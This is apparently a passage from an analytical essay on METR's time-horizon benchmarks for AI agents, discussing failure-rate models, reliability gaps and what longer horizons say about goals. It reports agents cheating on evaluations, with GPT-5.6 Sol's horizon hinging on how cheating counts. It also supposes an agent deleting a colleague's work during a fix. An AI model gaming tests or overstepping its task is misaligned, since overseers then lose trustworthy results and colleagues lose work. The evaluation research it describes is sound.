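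METR's tasks are now too short to measure the strongest models well. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks are that long, as the technology news site The Decoder points out. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the human times for the rest. METR's progress report (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

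Cheating has made the measurements even less certain. METR (2026) gives three estimates of the horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same runs. The horizon is about 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. It is 71 hours if those attempts are excluded, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

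The tasks also cover a narrow range of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the original tasks all involved software or research, and that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task.

### A constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for these curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human working time that a task contains. If its 50 per cent horizon is T₅₀, its chance of completing a task of length t is

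S(t) = (1/2)^(t / T₅₀)

The horizon then works like a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work.

The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80 per cent horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50 per cent horizon, which makes the 50 per cent horizon about 3.1 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language model when Ord wrote, the 50 per cent horizon was 59 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon was 15 minutes, a ratio of about 4. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data.

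People's results fitted the constant-failure-rate model less well. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20 per cent of the 12-hour ones. The model predicts about 0.4 per cent at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. Ord gives the prediction as 6.25 per cent, so people depart from the model even more than Ord thought.

A constant failure rate doesn't imply that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes, though Ord took it as a sign that they are. An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes also has a constant failure rate, just lower than if it repaired none. To measure recovery, a researcher would have to introduce mistakes into a run and count how many the agent repairs.

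### The gap between 50 and 80 per cent

Claude Opus 4.5 fits the model much worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On METR's older set of tasks, its 50 per cent horizon was 289 minutes, and METR put its 80 per cent horizon at 27 minutes. The ratio between the two is 10.7, more than three times the predicted value.

One possible explanation is that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. For example, an agent fixing a bug might be most likely to fail while looking for the fault, and have mostly routine work left once it has found it. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord came to think the rate falls in February 2026.

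But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same gap, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1,100 minutes on 60 per cent of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40 per cent, whatever their length. Its failure rate is constant within each task. Over the whole set, though, it completes 80 per cent of 28-minute tasks and 50 per cent of 291-minute tasks, which almost exactly matches Claude Opus 4.5. Faulty or unfair short tasks could also lower the 80 per cent horizon.

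Chance may account for part of the gap too. The 289-minute estimate has a 95 per cent interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 may also be unusual, since Zhao's fitted curves for o3 and GPT-5 on the same set of tasks imply ratios of about 3.7 and 3.5, close to what Ord's model predicts.

Zhao shows mathematically that these curves can't settle whether the failure rate falls during a task, however precisely METR measures them, but that repeated runs of the same task may help. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of an equally hard two-hour task succeeds. This also holds on average for a mix of easy and hard tasks, provided the mix is the same at every length. If the rate fell during a task, the single two-hour run would be more likely to succeed than the pair of one-hour runs.

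In METR's data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. For five leading models on the older set of tasks, the results pointed to a rising one, as one would expect if mistakes led to more mistakes. On the newer set, the evidence for a rising rate disappeared when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The analysis also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer. If long tasks are instead harder from the start, the apparent rise says little about what happens during a run. (The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao says AI assistants did much of the mathematics and writing.)

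The choice between these explanations matters most to someone who needs high reliability. With a 50 per cent horizon of 291 minutes, a constant failure rate implies a 99 per cent horizon of about 4 minutes. The invented mixture of easy and hard tasks has the same 50 per cent horizon, but its 99 per cent horizon is about 1 minute.

### Long tasks in ordinary work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some evidence from actual use rather than benchmarks. The company's researchers regularly give agents tasks that would take a person several hours. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks over the previous six months.

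OpenAI doesn't say what these interventions were. A researcher may have corrected a mistake, supplied a missing fact or asked for something different. If many were corrections, researchers did some of the repair that makes long tasks possible, and the agent and researcher achieved the successes together. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the figures exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes.

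METR's horizons may therefore overstate how long an agent can work alone in an office or laboratory. Ord lists several ways in which the original benchmark tasks were easier than real work, including that software could score all of them and that the agent never had to deal with other agents. However, interventions in real work may understate how long an agent could work alone, because a researcher might step in to save time when the agent would eventually have found its own mistake.

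OpenAI also says it now has an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up very little of what the agents write. This is evidence that agents are getting better at long tasks, but not that they can choose and manage a long project themselves.

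### From poor classical planning to no long-run pursuit

Poor results on the early planning tests wouldn't by themselves show that language models can't pursue a goal for long. That conclusion also requires the premise that an agent needs a complete and correct plan before it starts. In any case, the strongest models no longer do badly on those tests.

That premise holds for some tasks, such as Sokoban, where one wrong push can make the goal unreachable. Where mistakes are reversible, an agent with a flawed plan can do better than one with a flawless plan, as in the 100-step example. In the puzzle experiments, models failed even when Shojaee and colleagues gave them the right method. So for many long tasks, a forecaster can learn little from a classical planning score without a measure of how well the agent corrects its mistakes.

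A good test would separately vary whether an agent's plan is flawless or has known errors, and whether the agent can revise the plan or code enforces it. If the premise is right, agents with the flawed plan should do badly even when they can revise it. Oota and colleagues compared fixed and revised plans, with mixed results, but didn't control how good the plans were.

### From rising horizons to coherent goals

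Agents' task horizons have grown from minutes to many hours. This growth is evidence that agents increasingly have stable goals of their own only if succeeding at a longer task requires an agent to hold on to the goal more firmly.

An agent that can complete longer tasks may not be more committed to its goal. If its accuracy per step rises from 0.99 to 0.999, it can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success, even if its goal hasn't changed. Much of its persistence can also come from the prompt and the available checks.

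If agents have become better at adapting to mistakes, as Kwa and colleagues think, then rising horizons do partly reflect wanting in Soares's behavioural sense. But they don't show which goal an agent is pursuing. An agent that cheats on a task may be persistently pursuing a high score, and GPT-5.6 Sol's longest horizon estimate comes from counting its cheating as success.

Researchers could test whether longer horizons come with more coherent goals by changing the goal partway through long tasks, as Menon and colleagues did in the simulated fund, and comparing models with short and long horizons. They could make the same comparison on tasks that reward cheating, such as those in *ImpossibleBench*. If the premise is right, models with longer horizons should keep to the user's purpose more consistently. If those models are only more reliable at doing whatever the prompt and the checks reward,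 their horizons are poor evidence about their goals.

### From frequent revision to unpredictability

If an agent keeps changing its plan, each step can't be predicted from the original plan. This makes the result unpredictable only if predicting the result requires predicting the steps.

Repair often makes the result of a task easier to predict. In a task of 100 steps, an agent with a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right succeeds 37 per cent of the time if it repairs nothing, so an observer who always predicts failure is right 63 per cent of the time. If the agent repairs nine mistakes in ten, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, and an observer who always predicts success is right equally often. The observer can predict the outcome more reliably but knows less about what the agent will do at step 60. Similarly, it was hard to predict what Agre and Chapman's walkers would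 do at the fence, but easy to predict that they would reach the subway station.

This reassurance has two limits. First, Hägele and colleagues found that when agents fail, their failures tend to vary more from one attempt to the next on long tasks. Second, a supervisor often cares about the steps as well as the result. An agent might fix a bug every time but occasionally delete a colleague's work in the process, which a forecast of its success rate wouldn't show.

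Researchers could easily use repeated runs to test whether letting an agent revise its plan makes it harder to predict. Observers would read the agent's first plan and predict its next few actions, which files it will change, whether it will break any rules and whether it will succeed. Comparing their accuracy for agents that are allowed to revise their plans and agents that are not would show which of these predictions revision makes harder.
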